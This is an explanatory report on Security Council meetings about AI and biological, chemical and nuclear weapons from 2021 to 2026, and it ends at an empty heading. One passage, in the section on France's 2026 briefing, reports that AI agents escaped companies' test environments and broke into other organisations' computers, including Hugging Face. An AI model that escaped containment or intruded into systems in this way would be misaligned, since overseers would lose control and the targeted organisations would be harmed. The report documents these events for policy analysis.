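# How the UN Security Council has debated artificial intelligence and mass-casualty weapons

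## What the Security Council can do and how it works

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Its fifteen member states can impose sanctions, authorise military force and issue orders that every UN member must carry out. The General Assembly, which includes all UN members, can debate the same dangers but can usually only make recommendations. Since July 2023 the Council has held formal meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), where speakers have repeatedly raised its implications for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The Council's rules make it fairly easy to hold such a meeting but much harder to agree on anything afterwards.

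### Members and votes

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, gives five states permanent seats on the Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms, and a departing member cannot stand for immediate re-election. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave on 31 December. The United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe* announces their successors.

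A different member chairs the Council each month as its president. The president can propose meetings on subjects it chooses, in addition to the Council's regular business. Because the fifteen members take turns, an elected member holds the presidency once or twice in its term, which gives it little time to get the Council to take up a new subject.

Each member has one vote. Article 27 of the Charter distinguishes decisions on "procedural matters", which need any nine votes, from those on "all other matters", which diplomats call substantive. A substantive decision also needs nine votes, but any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, which is known as the veto. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member that disagrees with a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text still passes if nine others support it.

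According to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, the United States vetoed two draft resolutions on Gaza in 2025 that all fourteen other members supported. The forecast also notes that France and the United Kingdom abstained that year, along with three elected European members, on a resolution about the war in Ukraine, which still passed. A draft can also fail without a veto if seven members abstain or vote against it, because that leaves only eight of the nine votes it needs.

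The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, including whether to hold a meeting. In March 2018, for instance, the Council took a procedural vote on whether to hear the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on Syria. The proposal failed because too few members supported it, not because of a veto. A single permanent member therefore cannot prevent the Council from discussing a subject if nine other members want to, but it can block any resolution that might follow.

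### Article 39 and Chapter VII

The Council's milder powers are in Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. There it may investigate a situation that could lead to conflict and recommend ways to settle it. Its powers of compulsion are in Chapter VII, and the way into them is Article 39, under which the Council determines whether a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression" exists. Once it has made that finding, it can recommend a response or order one:

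- Article 41 covers measures short of force. The Council can require states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations.
- Article 42 covers force "by air, sea, or land", if the Council considers that the milder measures would fail or have failed.

Under Article 25, UN members have agreed in advance to carry out the Council's decisions.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes findings under Article 39 as political more than legal, and the Council has applied the term to much more than cross-border attacks. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. In 2020 it was more guarded about COVID-19, using the language of Chapter VI to call it "likely to endanger" peace and security.

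If a virus can qualify as a threat to the peace, there seems to be no legal reason why a use of AI could not. Security Council Report calls the Charter technology-neutral because its main rules concern the effects of an act, not the means. It cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that the rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. It is less settled how Articles 41 and 42 apply to digital technology. Some lawyers read "other means of communication" in Article 41 as covering digital networks, but the reference in Article 42 to air, sea and land forces fits cyber operations less well.

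There is little practice on how Article 39 applies to AI, however. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 policy paper from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, lists the relation between the two as underdeveloped. Most findings under Article 39 concern a particular country or conflict, but the Council has also legislated against a general danger. Notably, resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors.

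The UN Charter gives both the Security Council and the General Assembly a role in arms control. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, while Article 11 says the Assembly may consider the principles of disarmament and make recommendations on them. Governments that want the Assembly to take the lead on AI and weapons can therefore cite the Charter, as can those that want the Council involved.

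### Forms of meeting

Under its provisional rules of procedure, the Council meets in public unless it decides otherwise. The Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current guide to its working methods, sets out several kinds of public meeting. The briefing and the open debate matter most for AI. Members have also developed informal gatherings that the rules do not cover.

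| Form | Who presides | Who may speak | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | The Council president | Invited experts or officials, then Council members; as a rule, no other states | Formal and public, with a verbatim record |
| Open debate | The Council president | Council members, and other UN members that ask to take part; experts may brief first | Formal and public, with a verbatim record |
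| Arria-formula meeting | The member or members that convene it | Council members that choose to attend, and any state, organisation or individual the conveners invite | Informal; usually no record and no outcome |
| Informal interactive dialogue | The Council president | Council members and invited guests, often officials of states outside the Council | Informal and closed; off the record |

Before an open debate, the presidency usually circulates a concept note, a short paper that sets out the subject and questions for speakers to address. Speakers should keep to five minutes, according to the guide. Most arrive with a prepared text, so a formal meeting is mainly a series of statements of national positions, and delegations negotiate elsewhere in private.

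The Arria-formula meeting is named after Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador. In March 1992, while he held the Council's presidency, a Croatian priest wanted to tell members about the violence he had seen in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Arria could find no formal way to hear him, so he invited his colleagues to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020) recounts that members have since used the format for subjects on which they could not agree to meet formally, such as climate change in 2013. It needs no consensus, and members who object can stay away. Formal action sometimes follows, as when Poland convened an Arria-formula meeting on people with disabilities in armed conflict in December 2018 and the Council adopted a resolution on the subject the following June.

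An informal interactive dialogue is more discreet. All members attend and the president chairs, but the Council does not announce the session in the UN's daily journal. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022) traces the name to 2009, when members wanted to discuss the war in Sri Lanka but some strongly opposed any appearance of putting it on the Council's formal agenda. The format suits a frank exchange, but it makes it hard to find out afterwards what a government said.

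### Products and the agreement each needs

Texts that the Council agrees on are usually called "products". Resolutions carry the most weight, and the Council issues nearly all its binding orders as resolutions. Presidential statements rank second, and the president reads them out at a formal meeting on behalf of the whole Council. Press statements rank lowest. The president reads them to journalists, and they are not formal Council documents.

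A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. According to the United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council*, presidential and press statements need consensus, which means that none of the fifteen members objects. An elected member, which has no veto over resolutions, can therefore block a presidential statement as effectively as China or the United States can.

One member, the "penholder", drafts a statement and negotiates it with the others. It then places the draft under a "silence procedure", which means the text is agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. According to the UN Security Council guide, any member may ask for more time or "break silence". No public vote records who objected, and often the only outward sign of an objection is that no statement appears.

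When the Council votes, a member with doubts about a text can abstain and let it pass. The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, and Security Council Report calculates that only 61.4 percent of them had the support of all fifteen members. The other 17 passed despite abstentions or votes against, and any one of the dissenters could have blocked the same text had it been a presidential statement, which requires consensus. The rough equivalent of abstaining under consensus is to dissociate from a statement, as Lebanon did in 2011 and Venezuela did for two paragraphs of a statement in 2015. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a standard reference work, notes that no dissociation has ever invalidated a statement. But dissociation helps only if the member is willing to let the statement go ahead.

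The Council now reaches consensus less often. It adopted an average of 22 presidential statements a year from 2011 to 2020, then six in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Press statements fell from an average of about 88 a year in the decade to 2022 to 34 in 2025. So if the Council issued nothing on a subject in these years, that is only weak evidence that its members were hostile to the subject itself.

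Sources disagree about how much legal weight a presidential statement can carry. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, argue that a decision's legal force depends on its content, not its format. They point out that the Charter refers only to "decisions" and never uses the word "resolution". They list seven presidential statements from 2015 in which the Council "demands" something, such as the release of schoolgirls abducted in Nigeria by the armed group Boko Haram. An earlier study by Security Council Report concluded from the Council's practice that the Council does not use presidential or press statements to make binding decisions.

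The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The demands that Sievers and Daws quote address armed groups and the parties to particular wars, and none creates a new duty for all states. It seems that a presidential statement could be binding in principle, but that governments would expect a resolution for a general rule on something like AI.

Even a resolution is not necessarily binding, since many contain only recommendations or appeals. In March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. The United States called it non-binding, while China, Mozambique and Sierra Leone maintained that it was binding, according to the law article *Binding or Not?* (2024). A resolution that makes a finding under Article 39, cites Chapter VII and says that the Council "decides" leaves much less room for such disagreement.

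### Mass-casualty weapons, and where AI comes in

Mass-casualty weapons are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which UN documents call weapons of mass destruction. The UN's definition dates from 1948 and comes from the Commission for Conventional Armaments, which the Security Council had set up a year earlier. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), the commission named atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, and added any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. AI is not on that list and does not obviously belong there. It matters because it might affect the listed weapons in two quite different ways.

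One risk is that AI could help somebody acquire or design a weapon. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes a suitable organism, the skill to grow it and a means of spreading it, and lack of skill has been a major obstacle. An AI model that explains the scientific literature or works out why a laboratory procedure failed could supply some of that skill, and more specialised tools could help to design a toxic molecule. Security Council Report notes that states have warned that AI could lower the cost and expertise that biological weapons require. The knowledge is hard to regulate because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses. Much of what would help a poisoner also helps a chemist looking for a new drug. Concern about acquisition centres on non-state actors such as terrorist groups, though a government with a secret weapons programme could use the same help.

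AI could also enter the command systems of states that already have nuclear weapons. These systems include the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the officers who judge whether a warning is real, the leader who decides whether to launch, and the communications that carry the order. AI could be used at any of these stages. In the extreme case, a machine would launch a weapon by itself. The principle of human control over nuclear use is meant to rule this out by requiring that a person always make that decision, but it does less about the earlier stages. A leader with a few minutes to decide may depend on a warning produced by software, and many AI systems are so opaque that nobody could check in that time how they reached their conclusions.

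The politics of the two problems also differ. All five permanent members have an interest in a Council rule against AI-aided acquisition, because it would mostly restrain terrorists and the states or companies that might let them obtain dangerous tools. A rule on nuclear command would apply to all five members' own nuclear arsenals, and each of them could veto it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist attempts to regulate it.

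## How artificial intelligence came before the Council, 2021 to 2026

The Council's agenda has no item devoted to AI. The formal meetings on AI took place because a government interested in the subject held the presidency and used part of its month for it. The British, American and Korean presidencies all avoided an argument over a new item by using an existing one, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost any subject. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, creating an item on AI would take more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists.

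The table gives briefers only for the formal meetings, since the informal ones leave no verbatim record.

| Date | Convener | Form | Briefers | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | China, with Kenya and Mexico | Arria-formula meeting | – | The impact of emerging technologies on international peace and security |
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing (meeting 9381) | António Guterres, UN secretary-general; Jack Clark, Anthropic; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security |
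| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Arria-formula meeting | – | AI's impact on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing (meeting 9821) | Guterres; Yann LeCun, Meta; Fei-Fei Li, Stanford University | Artificial intelligence and the maintenance of international peace and security |
| 4 April 2025 | France, Greece and the Republic of Korea | Arria-formula meeting | – | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI for maintaining international peace and security |
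| 24 September 2025, continued on 25 and 26 September | Republic of Korea | Open debate (meeting 10005) | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi, Stanford University | Artificial intelligence and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | Held under France's presidency | Informal interactive dialogue | – | Practical uses of AI in conflict prevention and resolution |
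| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Bengio; Sam Altman, OpenAI; Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Artificial intelligence and international security |
| 24 November 2026 | Held under Latvia's presidency | Open debate | Guterres | Conflict resolution and technological change |

### From emerging technologies to AI

In May 2021, China joined Kenya and Mexico in convening an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies in general, including AI. Meetings in this format cannot lead to a decision, but this one took place two years before Britain called a meeting on AI alone. Formal meetings followed on cybersecurity in June 2021, technology in peacekeeping that August, and technology and security in May 2022. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast for July of that year, speakers raised AI at some of these meetings too.

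Britain held the Council presidency in July 2023 and chose AI as a subject. In late June its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, told PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, that Britain wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how international cooperation could promote its safe use (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023).

The British government also had its own AI programme to promote. It had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and on 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. In a government press release, the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, called the Council briefing "an important milestone" and also promoted the summit. The Council meeting let Britain present its national policy to fourteen other governments four months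 before the summit in England, to which it invited many of them.

On 14 July 2023 the British ambassador wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres to announce the date and theme of the meeting, and attached a concept note. The UN issued the letter as document S/2023/528 on 17 July, one day before the meeting. Britain invited the briefers and sent its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, to chair. It did not have to negotiate a text, since nobody expected the meeting to produce one. According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Guterres opened his briefing by thanking Britain for "the first debate on artificial intelligence (AI) ever held in the Security Council".

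### The American and Korean meetings

Seventeen months passed before the next formal meeting. In between, Albania and the United Arab Emirates convened an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation in December 2023, the last month of their terms on the Council. The theme was only distantly related to weapons, but the meeting shows how an elected member that is about to leave, and may not hold the presidency again, can still use the informal format to raise a subject.

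During its Council presidency in December 2024, the United States made AI the subject of one of its "signature events", the meetings a presidency picks to highlight its own priorities. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting, a month before the Biden administration left office. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the stated aim in the American concept note was to build on the Council's earlier discussions of emerging technologies. The United States had already launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023 and invited other states to endorse it.

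The Arria-formula meeting of April 2025 looks in hindsight like a trial run for later formal meetings on AI. France, Greece and the Republic of Korea convened it, and Korea and France later held formal meetings on AI during their Council presidencies, Korea after five months and France after seventeen. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most participating members welcomed further Council engagement. Several wanted peacekeeping missions to use AI for early warning. One member suggested that the whole Council could periodically review the threats from new technologies, as some of its committees had done. The meeting therefore gave Korea some evidence that a formal meeting would be welcome, without risking a public dispute during its presidency.

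Korea made AI the signature event of its September 2025 presidency and proposed the Council's first open debate on the subject. It gave its reasons in its concept note, the annex to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025). In 2024 it had co-hosted a summit in Seoul on military AI and hosted another on AI safety, and it had co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Korea evidently saw no conflict between working through the Assembly and through the Council.

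The timing helped, because heads of state and government come to New York every September for the General Assembly's high-level week, and the country holding the Council presidency that month can draw leaders and ministers to its meetings. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate himself. It ran over three days, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

Korea expected many speakers, so it asked them to keep to three minutes instead of the Council's usual five and encouraged states to make joint statements. An open debate gives a much better picture of what the wider membership thinks than a briefing does, but three minutes is barely enough to state a position and too short to respond to others.

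Korea asked little of the Council as a body. It said that the Council had a "distinct role to play" where AI touched on its existing responsibilities, such as conflict prevention and the monitoring of weapons proliferation, and that it could draw attention to risks that other UN bodies might miss. The stated objectives were to exchange views, share national approaches and consider what the Council's role might be. Such modest aims can help a presidency attract a high turnout, because states that doubt whether the Council should deal with AI can attend the debate and say so.

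### France and the meetings of late 2026

France used its September 2026 presidency to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It had already hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where it endorsed a declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI.

Three weeks before the briefing, also in September, members had held a closed informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The briefing was public and dealt with the dangers of AI.

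The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the briefing of 23 September as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. In the preceding months, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from companies' test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke at the briefing, ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that both had called for slower AI development. Governments had also become more interested in AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that week's General Assembly debate. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

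France still had to explain why loss of control was a matter for the Security Council, which deals with war and peace, not product safety. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain. Before the meeting, a European diplomat speaking anonymously gave Reuters a different reason, which appears in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. The diplomat said the key question was whether "algorithms interacting with each other" might one day start a war, and that such issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate".

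The French argument fits the Council's past practice more easily than the diplomat's scenario does. Resolution 1540 already deals with terrorists who seek biological and chemical weapons, and AI would give them a new way to pursue those weapons. The diplomat's scenario has no culprit for the Council to sanction. Its nearest precedent may be the Ebola outbreak of 2014, which the Council treated as a threat to the peace although nobody had intended it.

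The presidency rotates in the English alphabetical order of members' names, so it passed from France to Greece in October and to Latvia in November. On 24 November the Council held an open debate on whether conflict resolution can keep pace with technological change. The debate covered AI alongside drones and disinformation, much as China's meeting in 2021 had covered it alongside other new technologies.

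Six days earlier, the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security had met for the first time, *Security Council LIVE* (UN News, 2026) reports. In March, Security Council Report had recommended a group of that name and called the Council's engagement with technology "limited, fragmented, and politically contested".

The dates in the table support the description "fragmented". The first four formal meetings on AI were seventeen, nine and twelve months apart, and their timing depended on when an interested government held the Council presidency. Each presidency also chose its own angle and did not have to take up what the previous meeting had left unfinished. An expert group that meets regularly could make discussion of AI less dependent on the rotating presidency, if members keep the group going.

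### Weapons in the concept notes

Britain and Korea both mentioned mass-casualty weapons in their concept notes, but only in passing. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before the meeting, summarises Britain's note. The note began with the benefits of AI, which could improve early warning of conflict, help to monitor ceasefires and support mediators. It then turned to misuse by states and non-state actors, chiefly through disinformation and hate speech. After that, Britain added that AI might increase the capacity for cyberattacks and help "to design bioweapons and weapons of mass destruction". Biological weapons are already a kind of weapon of mass destruction, so naming them separately suggests that the drafters had them most in mind.

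Korea devoted only half a sentence to weapons of mass destruction. It called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology" and warned that people could misuse it to spread disinformation, conduct cyberattacks or "design new types of weapons of mass destruction". It did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons individually. Korea probably did not mean to exclude the more familiar worry that AI might help someone make a known weapon, although "new types", read strictly, covers only weapons that nobody has yet invented. It also said that AI could help to monitor the risk of proliferation, a benefit that the summary of Britain's note does not include.

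| | United Kingdom, 2023 (S/2023/528) | Republic of Korea, 2025 (S/2025/593) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Design of "bioweapons and weapons of mass destruction" | Design of "new types of weapons of mass destruction" |
| Other dangers | Disinformation, hate speech, cyberattacks | Disinformation, cyberattacks |
| Benefits for peace and security | Conflict analysis, early warning, ceasefire monitoring, mediation | Peacekeeping, conflict prevention, monitoring of proliferation risks, humanitarian response |
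| Question put to members about risk | How to monitor and prevent the risk that AI worsens conflicts | Which misuses are most urgent, and what the Council can do about them with its existing tools |

Both governments wrote about design, which is part of the problem of acquisition. Korea's note came closest to nuclear command when it mentioned the spread of AI "decision-support systems", but it did not connect them with nuclear weapons. The guiding questions that Security Council Report quotes from the British note do not mention mass-casualty weapons, and neither do those in Korea's note. Speakers could raise these weapons under the general questions about risk, but they could also answer all of the presidency's questions without mentioning them.

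In 2026 France made the biological and chemical fields central to its case for holding a meeting. Britain and Korea had mentioned weapons of mass destruction only as one possible misuse of AI among several. The change gave supporters and doubters of a Council role a more specific argument to debate.

### The choice of briefers

A concept note only suggests what members might discuss. A presidency can steer a meeting considerably by choosing the briefers, who speak first and for longer than the members.

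Britain's first choices to brief the Council in July 2023 were Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By the day of the meeting, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had replaced them. Both pairs included someone from a leading Western AI company and a prominent figure in Chinese AI, which suggests that Britain wanted the first meeting to present AI as a concern shared by China and the West.

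The Americans chose Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist in Meta's research division, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Korea had planned to invite one speaker from industry and one from academia, according to Security Council Report's *Overview* (2025), but ended up with two professors, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi. So companies were less represented in 2025 than in 2023, and no company then training frontier models had its own speaker at the Korean debate.

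France reversed this by bringing in three company heads at once. It also put Bengio before them, according to a French official cited in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). By then Bengio co-chaired the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly had created in 2025. Guterres, who had briefed the three earlier meetings on AI, was not among the four speakers.

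The choice of briefers closely matched France's theme. Altman's and Delangue's companies had been on opposite sides of the same break-in, and Amodei's company had reported similar cases with its own models. With these briefers, the meeting would have struggled to stay on opportunities and risks in general. Judging by Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), much of what they proposed concerned things that AI companies do or could do, such as measuring models' capabilities, testing them for danger and reporting incidents. The briefers named biological weapons and loss of control among the main risks.

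Company heads are well placed to talk about what their models know about biology and how their agents behave in tests, because they can see both, often before anyone outside does. But they also have products to sell and regulations to influence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Bengio acknowledged in his briefing that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He was also free to criticise the companies, and did so in front of their chief executives.

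None of the nine outside experts who briefed these four meetings specialised in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This may matter less for biological weapons, since part of the question is what the models can do, though a model's developer is not necessarily a good judge of how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen. It matters more for nuclear command, because an AI company has little reason to know how a nuclear-armed state handles its warning data, and the officials who do know are unlikely to explain it in public. The choice of briefers therefore favoured the problem of acquisition and left nuclear command mostly for the secretary-general and the member states to raise.

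Zeng was also the only briefer from a Chinese institution. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI, but all three companies that France invited are American. The Council therefore discussed the dangers of the most capable models without hearing from anyone who builds them in China.

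## What speakers said about biological and chemical weapons

Few Council members have raised biological or chemical weapons in the meetings on AI. In July 2023, three of the fifteen warned that AI could help someone obtain such weapons, or weapons of mass destruction in general, and in September 2025 only two did. The invited experts discussed the subject more. By September 2026 the head of an AI company was asking governments to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, although the evidence on how much AI helps was still limited.

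### How often members raised the subject

The table below counts members that said AI could help someone design, acquire or use biological or chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction in general. It excludes warnings about terrorism that name no such weapon and remarks about nuclear weapons alone. A separate column lists remarks that nearly qualified.

The July 2023 count uses the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the official verbatim record. The September 2025 count uses two United Nations transcripts titled *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, one (2025) for the first day of the open debate and the other for the second. Speech-recognition software produced both and misspelled Yoshua Bengio as "Joshua Vencio", but the passages about weapons are clear enough to count.

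It is harder to tell whether speakers raised biological or chemical weapons at the other two meetings. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), a transcript of the December 2024 briefing with a long summary, lists the main risks as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, growing inequality and weaker human control over military systems. The summary does not mention biological or chemical weapons. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the September 2026 meeting, includes remarks from all five permanent members, none about these weapons. Summaries and news stories leave things out, so a member may have raised the subject in passing at either meeting.

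| Meeting | Who spoke | Warned of AI-aided weapons | Remarks that came close |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 15 Council members | 3: Albania (biological), Brazil (chemical and biological), United Kingdom (mass destruction in general) | United States: the Council has experience with "dual-use capabilities" |
| December 2024 | 15 Council members | None in Digital Watch's summary | – |
| September 2025 | 15 Council members | 2: United Kingdom (chemical and biological), Guyana (mass destruction in general) | Republic of Korea: AI could help to monitor proliferation. Russia: too early to discuss AI and non-proliferation in the Council |
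| 24 September 2025 | 11 other states | None | Cambodia: threats to non-proliferation. Montenegro: design of novel weapons. Morocco: resolution 1540 as a model for AI |
| 25 September 2025 | Other states | At least 1: Guatemala (mass destruction in general) | Latvia: weaknesses in biosecurity. Ukraine: AI is harder to contain than weapons of mass destruction |
| September 2026 | 15 Council members | None in the remarks of the permanent five that 尚 and 谭 report | France: AI spreads dual-use expertise (in its case for the meeting) |

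False information received far more attention than biological and chemical weapons. Thirteen of the fifteen members mentioned it in some form in July 2023. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, asked a chatbot whether AI threatened international peace and security, and read its answer to the Council. It listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, and most members named similar threats.

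One likely reason is that governments, with only a few minutes each to speak, chose to discuss dangers they had already faced. France could point to disinformation campaigns under way in the Central African Republic and Mali, while an attack with a weapon made with the help of AI was still hypothetical.

Britain was the only permanent member to warn about biological or chemical weapons in 2023 or 2025. China said at both meetings that terrorists could misuse AI, but named no weapon. France talked both times about disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not biology or chemistry, so its choice of argument for the 2026 briefing was a change. Albania, Brazil and Guyana also raised the subject in those two years but have since left the Council, so Britain is the only one of the four still on it.

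Britain and South Korea also said less about weapons in the chamber than in the concept notes they wrote as council presidents. Britain's 2023 note named bioweapons, but its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, spoke only of "weapons of mass destruction". South Korea had warned in its note about the design of new types of these weapons, but President Lee Jae Myung mentioned weapons of mass destruction only once, when he said that AI could help to monitor their spread. Cleverly had similarly said that AI could help to stop proliferation as well as assist it, but neither speaker explained how.

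In the open debate of 2025, few states outside the Council raised the risk that AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. None of the eleven that spoke on the first day did so directly, though Montenegro mentioned "novel weapons" and Cambodia mentioned threats to non-proliferation, which might include such weapons. On the second day, Guatemala raised the risk explicitly. Latvia, which was about to join the Council, listed weaknesses in biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous organisms, among the challenges that AI presents.

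### From designing weapons to spreading expertise

Jack Clark of Anthropic was the first to explain to the Council why AI might matter for biological weapons. He said in July 2023 that a system that helps people to understand biology "may also be one that can be used to create biological weapons", an example of the dual-use problem.

Clark added that people find uses for an AI system after its release that its developers had not foreseen, so good intentions at the design stage are not enough. He also said that in 2023 there were no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems for misuse, which left companies knowing much more than governments about what their products could do. He concluded that regulation should begin with the ability to test a system for a particular capability or flaw.

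Secretary-General António Guterres, who spoke just before Clark, called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming", but did not say what he feared from biotechnology. He also said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, can move around the world "while leaving very little trace". A copy of an AI model is a computer file, which is harder for an inspector to find than a production plant or a stockpile.

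Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, drew much the same contrast in 2025. He argued that weapons of mass destruction are hard to acquire, develop and transfer, whereas AI has no physical borders. He worried that Russia might share its battlefield AI with North Korea or Iran. That differs from AI helping someone make a pathogen, but rules against either would be similarly hard to enforce.

The members that raised these weapons in 2023 did so briefly. Albania said that people might use AI to "design advanced biological weapons", a phrase close to the one in Britain's concept note. Cleverly warned that AI could aid a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction" by both states and non-state actors, but he did not say how AI would help them.

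Brazil went into the most detail, noting "with alarm" the news that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. But in the same speech, it argued that the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion of AI and warned against concentrating the discussion in the Council.

Albania and Brazil both spoke about weapon design. By 2025 the emphasis had begun to shift to access, the possibility that AI would let more people do what only specialists could do before. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, claimed that every diplomat, peacebuilder and terrorist now carried "superhuman expertise" in a smartphone. The dangers he listed included "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons, ultra accessible to malign actors", which covers both design and access. Guyana, the only other Council member to raise the subject that day,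 listed the "exploitation of weapons of mass destruction" among possible misuses and did not return to it.

Guterres also said in 2025 that AI "must never lower barriers to acquiring or using prohibited weapons". He did not name biological or chemical weapons, but the phrase covers both because international treaties prohibit them. This warning was more precise than his 2023 warning, and he made it while calling for regulation of military AI.

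Bengio gave the fullest account in that debate. He was chairing the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, and he presented three of its risks to the Council: concentration of power, malicious use, and loss of human control. On malicious use, he said that AI could lower the barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons, and that its capabilities in this area were already improving fast.

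He discussed these weapons in only part of a sentence and gave no measurements. The UN's press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*, mentions "bioweapons" but omits his warning about chemical weapons.

France also focused on access in its case for the September 2026 briefing, arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise easier to obtain. This claim was more modest than Brazil's or Lammy's and easier to defend. It could hold even if AI could not invent a new weapon, as long as AI could explain on request what had previously taken years of training to learn, and some of the people asking might be terrorists.

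The weak point of the French argument is that "expertise" covers both knowledge that can be written down, which AI models are good at supplying, and practical skill, which people acquire by working in a laboratory and making mistakes. A written answer may be a poor substitute for that skill. How dangerous the spread of expertise is depends on whether would-be attackers have been held back by a lack of written knowledge or a lack of practical skill.

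At the briefing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named two main risks: misuse, and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his example of misuse was bioterrorists building biological weapons. Amodei argued that both risks were serious enough for the Council to consider, and that governments should not leave them to economic or technology ministries alone.

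Amodei also gave a new example of AI's benefits. His company had announced the same day that its AI, Claude, had discovered an enzyme system with features like those of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. He called the finding preliminary and, according to Xinhua, suggested that it might be useful in gene therapy. The finding also illustrated the problem Clark had described three years earlier, since an AI that can make such discoveries has knowledge of biology that other people might want to misuse.

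Bengio returned to the subject at the same meeting, putting "catastrophic misuse" first among three threats that called for international cooperation. Xinhua's account does not link the phrase to a particular weapon. He also said that no country could contain the risks of frontier AI by itself. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Council that AI companies themselves admitted the risks could be catastrophic.

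### Who disputed the warnings

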